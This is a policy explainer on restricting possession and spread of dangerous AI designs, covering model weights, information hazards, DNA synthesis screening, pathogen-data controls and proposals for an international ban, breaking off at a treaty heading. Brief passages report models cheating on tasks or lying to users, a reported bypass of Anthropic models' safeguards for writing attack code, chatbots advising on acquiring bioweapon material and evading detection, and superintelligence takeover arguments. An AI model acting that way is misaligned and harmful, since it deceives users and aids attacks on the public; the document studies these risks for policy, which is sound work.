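# Prohibiting possession of dangerous AI designs: the law and policy of restricting AI design information

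## What an AI design specification is and what it means to forbid having one

People build artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely out of information: mathematical plans, computer code, training know-how, and the data files that training produces. Most of this information costs almost nothing to copy. As AI systems have become better at tasks that can also help attackers, such as finding security holes in software, some researchers and officials have proposed that the law restrict the information itself, much as governments restrict nuclear weapon designs. Their proposals range from an international ban on certain research to licence requirements for companies that send their models abroad. Opponents reply that information should stay free and that the law should punish harmful use.

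An AI design specification is enough information, or nearly enough, to build or run a given AI system. It has several layers, and a rule that works for one layer can fail completely for another.

### The layers of a design

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose the form of the calculations and supply a large body of text or images. A training program then adjusts the parameters step by step until the network predicts that material well. Running the finished network to get answers is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or "compute". *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) says that powerful AI needs compute, algorithms and informational inputs such as data. Algorithms and data are information,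 while compute is physical. For the largest models, it sits in big, expensive data centres that a government can find and count.

The architecture is the plan of the network. It specifies which calculations the network performs, in what order and at what size, and a few pages of mathematics can describe it. Most of today's language models are based on one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A competent programmer who has read their paper can write the code without seeing the original. Companies often keep the details of newer architectures secret, but outsiders can infer part of an architecture from a model's outputs and response times, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). An architecture alone does nothing useful, because its parameters have no values yet.

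Training and inference code consists of text files that turn the plan into something a computer can execute. A complete custom training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines, but that is only a few megabytes, small enough to e-mail or copy in seconds. To use it for training, the holder also needs data, a large cluster of chips and engineers who understand the code. Using inference code requires much less, but it is useless without a trained model.

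A data recipe states which material goes into training, how to clean it and in what proportions to mix it. The recipe fits in a document or an engineer's memory, but the data can be large. The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, takes up about 800 gigabytes. A good recipe can help a smaller model match a larger one. Microsoft trained its Phi models on textbook-style material, part of it machine-written, and Kembery reports that they matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters on standard tests. The recipe's holder still has to gather or generate the material and pay for the training.

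Algorithmic insights are the hardest layer to define. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding weights, raw datasets and anything already public in the field. The category overlaps with the layers above, since a new architecture or a new way to filter data is also an insight. Some insights take a large codebase to implement, while others can be conveyed in a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop in 2025 said the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

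How useful an insight is depends on its holder's other resources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that someone who had stolen this method before its publication would have gained a way to improve every language model they could afford to train, but not a working model. A thief without compute, data and talent could still sell the method to someone who had them. Methods applied after the main training cost less to use, so a small team could apply them to a model that is already public. The resources needed to use a design also fall over time. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a design that only a large company can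 use this year may be within reach of a much smaller group a few years later.

Model weights are the parameter values set by training, and they exist only as files. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common way to store them, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A model with three billion parameters needs about six gigabytes. Nobody can memorize such a file, but a person can copy it without understanding it. Because the weights are already trained, anyone who has them, along with inference code and enough chips to run them, can use the model's capabilities immediately and train it further for new purposes. The weights can also reveal some of the insights used to develop the model.

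*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes two ways developers handle model weights. The leading US laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sold access over the internet. Their customers can use a model without ever holding its design. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and users run the models themselves.

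Finally, a chip design describes the hardware this all runs on. It too consists of files, often very large ones, that a thief can copy. But the files are useless without a factory that can make the chip, and Kembery, drawing on earlier work on compute governance, notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is extremely concentrated. Regulators can therefore act at the factory. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, manufacturers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the company that designed them lacks approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

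The same know-how may exist in several of these forms at once. A training method can be written in code, described in an internal memo and remembered by the people who devised it, and a rule that covers only the code does not cover what those people remember. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks degrees of publication from the mere idea through the concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-English), the detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to the ready-made product. The less a researcher shares, the more skill an imitator needs. A prohibition has to start somewhere on that scale, and one that starts at trained models mostly covers large files, while one that starts at the detailed paper also covers ordinary scientific literature.

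### Dual-use and information hazard

A technology is dual-use when people can turn it to both beneficial and harmful ends. Hagendorff attributes the problem to a gap between the purpose scientists design an application for and the purposes users can put it to. In the summer of 2026, US officials treated the same AI capability as both dangerous and useful, depending on who had it. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the order reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and could use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Two weeks later the government cleared Mythos 5 for US organisations that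 operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Many algorithmic insights are dual-use in a way that is harder to regulate, because they improve a model's useful and dangerous capabilities together. A method that makes training cheaper, for example, has no harmful part that a regulator could ban separately.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for the danger in information itself, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes falsehoods and propaganda. Bostrom sorts hazards by how the information travels, and his categories fit the layers of an AI design rather well. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A file of model weights belongs in this category. A general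 idea creates an idea hazard when it is all the guidance a capable developer needs. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can help imitators. AI companies do this whenever they release a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as a concept that competitors could easily notice and reverse-engineer.

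Prohibiting AI designs can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to potent information, even if it is already published, saves an adversary from having to search for it. A law that listed forbidden designs precisely enough for citizens to obey it would also reveal to attackers which designs were worth having. Censorship can similarly backfire by drawing attention to what it bans. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

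The definition does not by itself justify banning anything. Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. He also warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He concludes that misuse of future knowledge could cause harms as severe as existential catastrophe, but he leaves the choice of policy open.

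### What a law can forbid

Laws restrict information by forbidding people to do particular things with it. Suppose a researcher works out a cheaper way to train a model that finds software flaws. She creates a design when she devises the method and writes the code, and from then on she possesses it. A colleague who accepts a copy receives it. She teaches it if she explains the method at a whiteboard, even though no file changes hands. She publishes it if she posts it on the open internet, transfers it if she sends it to a chosen partner, and exports it if that partner is abroad. A legislature can forbid any one of these acts and permit the rest.

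The boundaries between them are partly matters of legal definition. Under the US rule on "deemed exports", the government can require a foreign national inside the United States to have a licence before receiving something that it controls for export, as the former US official Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The order to Anthropic applied this rule to the company's own foreign employees in the United States. It also treated access to a model over the internet as an export, which Mondaq calls novel. Under that interpretation, a company can "export" a model while the weights stay on its own servers.

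Most criminal laws also require a certain state of mind, called the mental element. Suppose a student downloads two hundred models for a class project without knowing that one is on a list of forbidden designs. If the law requires no mental element, he commits an offence as soon as the download finishes. If it requires knowledge, he commits one only if he learns what the file is and keeps it. If it requires intent to harm, he can keep and study the model legally unless he plans to hurt someone with it.

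A knowledge requirement can protect people less than it seems to. The US chip rule of November 2026 requires a licence when an exporter has "knowledge" that chips will go to a data centre that sells more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, among others. According to Holland & Knight, regulators will presume that the exporter knew if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers. A similar presumption in a law on AI designs would oblige people to investigate the files they hold.

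A ban on possession reaches further than a ban on any other act. Publishing, teaching, transferring and exporting all make information available to someone else, but a possession ban also binds people who have done nothing with a design except keep it. It also covers most of the other offences before they happen, because nobody can send or post a file they do not have. Unless the legislature exempts existing copies, lawful owners become offenders on the day the ban takes effect. For popular open-weight models, that would mean a great many people. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba have passed one billion downloads.

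People cannot delete an algorithmic insight from memory the way they can delete a file, so a ban on possessing one would amount to a ban on knowing something. To avoid this, a legislature would have to limit the offence to recorded forms, such as weights and code, and control insights through rules on teaching and publication.

Supporters of early intervention have a serious reason for it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model's weights once someone has published them. A law that applies only after publication may therefore come too late to protect anything. This argument is strong for weights that only a few organisations hold, but much weaker for a design that people around the world have already downloaded.

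### Five positions

The proposals fall into five groups according to the acts they forbid and the people they bind. The most ambitious is a treaty like the one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Licensing has the most recent practice behind it, but that practice is unsettled. A January 2025 US rule put a general export control on the weights of the most advanced models, the next administration did not enforce it, and the November 2026 rule removed it. The order to Anthropic applied only to that company. In the same month as that order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. National Law Review reports that US government evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

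| Position | What the law forbids | To whom | Real or proposed instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban research and possession by treaty | Doing the banned research and holding the resulting designs | States that join and, through their laws, everyone under them | Proposed: MIRI's draft international agreement |
| Classify | Disclosing secret designs to people without authorisation | Everyone in the country, including the designs' own inventors | Real for nuclear weapons: US law treats their designs as "born secret", that is, classified from the moment of creation |
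| License transfer | Exporting or transferring a design without a licence | Companies and others who hold the design | Real: the US order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Criminalise designs made for one harm | Making, holding or supplying a tool built for that harm | Everyone in the country | Real: the UK offence covering AI image generators made to produce child sexual abuse images |
| Leave information free and regulate use | Harmful uses only | People and companies that use or operate AI systems | Real for many open-weight models: GLM-5.2, June 2026 |

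## How an AI design becomes dangerous in combination with other technologies

A file of model weights can cause harm only if someone runs it, and many of the harms that worry governments also require a laboratory, a factory or a vehicle. Restricting the design is therefore only one of several ways governments can intervene.

### Three kinds of combination

The simplest combination is a design plus the chips and data its holder needs to use it. Regulators have focused on the chips, partly because the compute used in training roughly indicates what the finished model can do. Kembery explains that a rule can set a compute threshold and require checks on any model above it before release. The European Union's AI Act contains such a threshold. This approach becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. Kembery cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, that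 the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, but warns that progress may reach unknown limits first.

An AI design can also become dangerous in combination with a physical technology. A model that proposes genetic sequences produces only text. To get an organism, somebody has to turn the text into DNA and then do skilled laboratory work, or program laboratory robots to do it. Software that steers a delivery drone to an address could steer an armed drone to the same place. In both cases the AI design supplies only part of what is needed to cause harm. Attacks on software require less, since a model that finds and exploits security flaws needs little more than a computer and a network connection.

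Finally, harmless pieces of information can become hazardous when someone combines them. In 1979, a US judge held that public facts about the hydrogen bomb were dangerous "in conjunction". In a more current example from biology, public databases hold many viral genetic sequences, and laboratories have measured how well different variants infect cells. Once someone links each sequence to its measurement, a model can start to learn what makes a virus spread. A rule applied to one item at a time will miss this danger, because each item is harmless on its own and usually has legitimate uses. Language models also do some of the collecting and connecting, so scattering the facts gives less protection than it did when a person had to find and understand each one.

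### An attack in four stages

A simple calculation helps in choosing which component to control. Suppose an attacker has to pass four stages: design something harmful, get the materials, produce it and deliver it. If success at one stage does not change the odds at the next, the chance of completing the attack is the four chances multiplied together. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Design | Materials | Production | Delivery | Whole attack |
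|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| AI helps with design | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Sellers of materials start screening buyers | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0009 |
| AI also helps with production | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0036 |
| AI also helps the buyer get past the screening | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.018 |

Without AI, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A model that nearly solves the design stage raises that to nine in a thousand. Strict screening of buyers then lowers it to 0.9 in a thousand, slightly below the original rate, even though anyone can still get the design.

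That result holds only if the model helps at just one stage. A general-purpose model that can help with a design can probably also answer questions when production goes wrong. If its answers raise the chance of successful production from 0.1 to 0.4, the overall chance rises to 0.0036 and screening no longer offsets the AI's help. If the model also coaches the buyer on how to look legitimate, the overall chance reaches 0.018, twice what it was before anyone screened.

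Cutting any stage tenfold cuts the total tenfold, whether that stage was the hardest or the easiest. A scarce component is still a good target because few firms sell it and officials can watch them.

In practice, the stages are not independent, because the same person usually attempts several of them. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who always succeeds at design and production, while the other nine always fail at both. The average chance of success at each of those stages is still 0.1. But an expert only has to obtain the materials and deliver the weapon, and the chance of doing both is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The chance across all attackers is therefore 0.01, ten times the original figure. AI could also change how many people try. If screening holds the chance per attempt at 0.0009 but ten times as many people try, the expected number of successful attacks still rises about ninefold.

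### What the laboratory evidence shows

The most important numbers in this model are the uplifts, meaning how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 at the design stage is a ninefold uplift. For production, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a standard laboratory virus from its known genetic sequence.

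Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet plus the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The preregistered outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three, against five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

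The result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and practised forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis that they had not planned beforehand. It estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

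If the whole production stage behaved like one of these tasks, an uplift of 1.4 would raise it from 0.1 to 0.14, and the top of the interval would raise it to about 0.26. Both are below the 0.4 in the table. But the trial covered only part of the chain. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so they did not test whether AI helps people obtain them. They also kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. Novices may get less from a model than trained people, because they cannot tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next.

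The trial's models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say that their result may not reflect the worst case for frontier models. Newer systems trained for biology, they note, make fewer errors in analysing sequences, the task on which the trial's participants got bad advice. Models have scored well on tests of biological knowledge in developers' own assessments, including documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, but Hong and colleagues think such tests may overstate how much a model helps in laboratory work.

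Some evidence also suggests that one model can help at several stages. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* recounts a New York Times report from April 2026 in which chatbots told scientists how to buy genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it. Some also brainstormed ways to escape detection. This is evidence of the advice models will give, and the trial shows how far advice can be from a working result. Still, the report makes the lower rows of the table harder to dismiss.

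### Parts, precursors and purposes

Legislators dealt with dangerous combinations long before AI. US firearms law requires owners to register "destructive devices" such as bombs and grenades. To catch people who keep a bomb in pieces, the definition also covers any combination of parts that is "designed or intended" for making such a device and that someone could readily assemble into one. Many of the parts are ordinary goods. In *United States v. Morningstar* (4th Cir. 1972), they were sticks of black powder and blasting caps. The government argued that these were a combination intended for use as a bomb, while the defendant argued that they were commercial explosives that Congress had left out of the definition.

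Intent distinguishes a bomber from a quarry owner who stores the same materials. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *14.26 Firearms—Destructive Devices—Component Parts (26 U.S.C. § 5861(d))*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly had components that he could readily assemble, intended to use them as a weapon, and had not registered them. The rule restricts possession of the components as a set but does not restrict each component individually.

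A legislature could copy this approach for AI by making it an offence to possess a model together with the equipment for an attack, with intent to carry one out. The offence would not cover ordinary users. But it would seldom let police intervene early, because they would have to link both the model and the equipment to one person and prove what he planned. The model might be on a server abroad while the equipment was in his garage.

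The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty, controls ingredients rather than formulas. It lists toxic chemicals and their precursors, the substances used to make them, in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, which member states may make only in small amounts for purposes such as medical research and protection. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry produces in bulk, which the treaty controls mostly through declarations and inspections. Schedule 2 falls between them. How strict the rules are therefore depends on a chemical's civilian value as well as its danger. Materials are easier to control this way than formulas because they take up space, come from factories and leave sales records, while any number of people can memorize a formula.

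Under the treaty, any toxic chemical or precursor, even one on no schedule, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit that purpose. Quantity therefore helps separate lawful from unlawful possession, as proof of intent does in the bomb cases. It would help much less with an AI model, since a single copy of the weights is as useful to its holder as a thousand copies.

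End-use export controls depend on how the buyer will use the goods. Part 744 of the US Export Administration Regulations requires a licence even for goods on no control list if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them in certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. No list could name every pump, valve and computer that a weapons programme might want, so the rule is based on the transaction. The November 2026 chip rule similarly tests what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers. End-use controls work only as well as exporters know their buyers, and they don't cover a design that anyone can download without a seller.

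### Screening DNA orders

Governments and companies have done the most work on one physical step, making DNA. Laboratories commonly send a sequence as text to a specialist company, which makes the DNA and ships it back. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that when a company screens an order, it compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and looks into the customer, then ships, delays or refuses the order. Screening controls the material rather than the information because researchers have already published the sequences of some of the worst pathogens in history.

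Screening began as a private initiative. Researchers made poliovirus chemically in 2002, and by the middle of that decade private developers had written screening software for voluntary use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of the sequence) with software that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged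 orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's laboratory and so bypass the supplier. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* had warned that such machines, paired with AI, might let someone make dangerous material in secret. The new policy requires a machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

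AI could make DNA screening less effective. Screening software has mostly looked for resemblance to known threats, and a model might propose a sequence that does the same harm but looks different. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a federal standard, due in October 2026, under which suppliers were to catch dangerous sequences by function rather than resemblance. Less than two weeks before the deadline, guidance on how to do this had not appeared. Predicting function from sequence is hard, and the best tools for it are biological AI models of the same general kind as those that might design sequences that screening misses.

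The larger gap is that the November policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress aim to close this gap. The Senate bill, from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every provider that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. It would not cover providers that sell only to customers elsewhere, and ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%. However, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty, to keep their access to the US market.

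Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030 that include having more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of them correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose, roughly in line with those goals, that four in five suppliers screen and that they stop nine in ten dangerous orders. A buyer who picks one supplier at random would then succeed 28% of the time (20% because the supplier does not screen and 8% because the screening fails). In the four-stage model, this cuts the chance of success at the materials stage from 0.2 to 0.056, and for the whole attack from 0.009 to about 0.0025. That is a large reduction, but the risk is still two and a half times its level without AI. Screening also does nothing to stop a buyer who knows which suppliers do not screen. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues want policies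 and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure where an order might go undetected.

### Restricting the data that trains biological models

A more recent proposal controls biological data, an ingredient of the AI design. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts these data into five levels by how much they would help a model acquire dangerous abilities. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The data move up to level 3 if the virus comes from a family that causes disease in people and its sequences are linked to measurements of properties such as transmissibility. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature. The step from level 1 to level 3 is in effect a combination rule, since adding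 the measurements makes the sequence sensitive.

Access would tighten with each level. At level 1, researchers would get the data through managed access with logs. At the top two levels, they would send their code to a secure computing environment and take away only checked results. Bloomfield and colleagues would also keep the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data inside that environment, so at the highest levels the data rules would restrict AI designs too.

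The evidence that training data matter comes from models whose developers excluded some. ESM3, a model of proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when trained without viral proteins, and Evo 2, a model of genomes, did poorly on human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting sequences that they had held back. So others can undo a developer's choice to exclude data if the weights are public and they have the data. The experiment also shows a limit of the proposal, which covers only newly created data and would leave existing public viral sequences available.

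Bloomfield and colleagues focus on restricting data because computing power and code are widely available, while good pathogen data take money, expertise and laboratory work to produce, making data the scarcer component for biological models, at least for now. They concede that some models predict how fit a virus is from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from level 1 data, restricting data at the upper levels will offer little protection.

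The main objection to restricting pathogen data is that it would harm public health. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) tests this against the first weeks of that pandemic, when researchers quickly needed data on a new virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and the early data are most valuable before anyone is sure.

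More than 100 researchers have endorsed limits of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), which contrasts them with the White House's Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI on massive scientific datasets. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had already gone further in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), which proposed banning the training of models on the most dangerous dual-use research and requiring licences to export high-end chips to restricted countries. British ministers are considering a screening law and whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and institutions with large collections of genome data.

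### The design or the scarcest physical component

Supporters of controlling the physical component argue that every biological design has to pass through a small number of suppliers before it can hurt anyone. ChinaTalk adds that screening is narrow, fairly easy to verify and cheap for AI developers, because the burden falls on the companies that make DNA. Developers seem to agree. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 that called for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They have an interest in rules that bind another industry, but leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA signed as well. Those leaders also have a commercial reason to support the rules, because responsible suppliers now compete with rivals that skip the expense.

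Supporters of controlling the design point out that each physical check guards against only one kind of harm. DNA screening does nothing to prevent attacks with chemical weapons or armed drones, while a single general-purpose model might help with these as well as biological weapons, at several stages of each. An attacker also needs only one careless supplier to get past a physical check. And a government cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, though it can tighten screening later. Supporters conclude that the design is worth controlling even if the controls have serious drawbacks, because it is the only component common to all the dangerous combinations.

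For biological attacks, screening has a stronger claim to priority than restricting AI designs. It acts on a stage that every attacker has to pass, leaves AI research alone, and still works after a design has spread. The case for also restricting designs depends on how much one model helps across the whole chain of steps in an attack. Hong and colleagues' trial could not measure this because it provided free materials and tested tasks separately. Attacks on software involve no biological materials or supplier to screen, so a government that wants to prevent them has to act on the model, on access to it, or on the chips that run it.

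## The case for an international ban on dangerous AI research and designs

DNA screening protects people because an attacker needs more than an AI model. Researchers who want an international ban worry that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could get past such obstacles without human help. Nobody is known to have built such a system. These researchers think that no checkpoint would stop it once it existed, so governments have to prevent its development everywhere, including the research that leads to it.

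### Why supporters want a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance team, gives a shorter version of the argument. An AI's behaviour comes from its trained parameters, and nobody can read the system's goals from those parameters or edit them by hand. A system with the wrong goals and greater abilities than people might wipe them out, either deliberately to stop them from building a rival or as a side effect of something else it was doing. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they might not survive this one to correct the mistake.

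The evidence so far comes from weaker systems. Users can still trick current models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Inferring a risk of extinction from these failures is a long step, and many experts reject it. Scher and colleagues therefore also argue from a much lower probability. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Scher and colleagues point out that governments tolerate nothing close to a 10% risk of disaster in nuclear power. The researchers' estimates are opinions, with no track record to check them against. Still, anyone who accepts a figure near 10% needs a very good reason to let development continue.

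In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a halt with three alternatives: a US government project to win the race, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate each alternative as high-risk for at least one kind of catastrophe. They rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for a lasting authoritarian regime. Because these ratings are their own judgements, they show how supporters of a halt see the choice but don't settle it.

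### Relinquishment and the vulnerable world

The idea of giving up a line of research predates today's AI. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine, describing his worries about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and huge facilities, but he expected the newer technologies to require little besides knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy called for "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He took the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents, and accepted that checking compliance would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

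Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might destroy the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, for example, controlling the materials would be useless because everybody already has them. Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing harmful acts by individuals and at cooperating with each other.

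Bostrom doubted that the world could or should stop technological development in general, and preferred to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. MIRI's proposal is closer to that than to a general halt, since it covers one field. It also depends on the fact that the physical resources needed to train a given AI model keep shrinking, which makes Bostrom's bomb a useful comparison.

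### Why a cap on computing power would not hold

The obvious way to stop the development of more powerful AI is to limit the computing used for training. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

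A fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. If each operation accomplishes *g* times as much as it did a year earlier, then after *t* years a run at a cap of *C* operations does what would have taken *C* × *g*^*t* operations with the original methods. This adjusted figure is called effective compute. Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3, so four years of progress would multiply the effective compute allowed under the cap by 3^4, or 81.

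*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) is the source of both their rate and the eight-month halving time. The 95% interval for that halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, equivalent to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. The table also shows the effect on a cluster of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), the largest cluster the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

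| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after four years, under a fixed cap | Time 16 H100s would then need for a job that first took two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 11 times | 68 days |
| 3 times | 81 times | 9 days |
| 5.3 times | about 780 times | 23 hours |
| 6 times | about 1,300 times | 14 hours |

The true rate could be outside this range. Ho and colleagues studied how well models predict text, using data up to 2023, so their estimate misses later gains from reasoning and from training after the main run. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites newer work showing that several of the most important innovations help large and small runs by different amounts. If small runs benefit less, a low cap would also slow the growth in effective compute. Estimates of how long a cap would remain effective therefore vary widely. Even at the lowest rate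 in the table, a cap would lose most of its effect within a few years.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes lowering the cap over time to offset algorithmic progress. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, holding capability constant would require cutting a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would fall from 16 H100s to a fifth of one, roughly equivalent to a high-end gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that an agreement has to restrict the research as well. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise calls limits on large training runs a solid start but not enough.

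Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of average progress. Another jump of that size could undermine an agreement with little warning, and a different kind of AI might need far less computing from the start.

A cap on computing would hinder some of this research, but probably not enough. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Researchers could have developed these on half the unmonitored allowance. Other innovations need larger tests, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale.

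### Article VIII of the draft treaty

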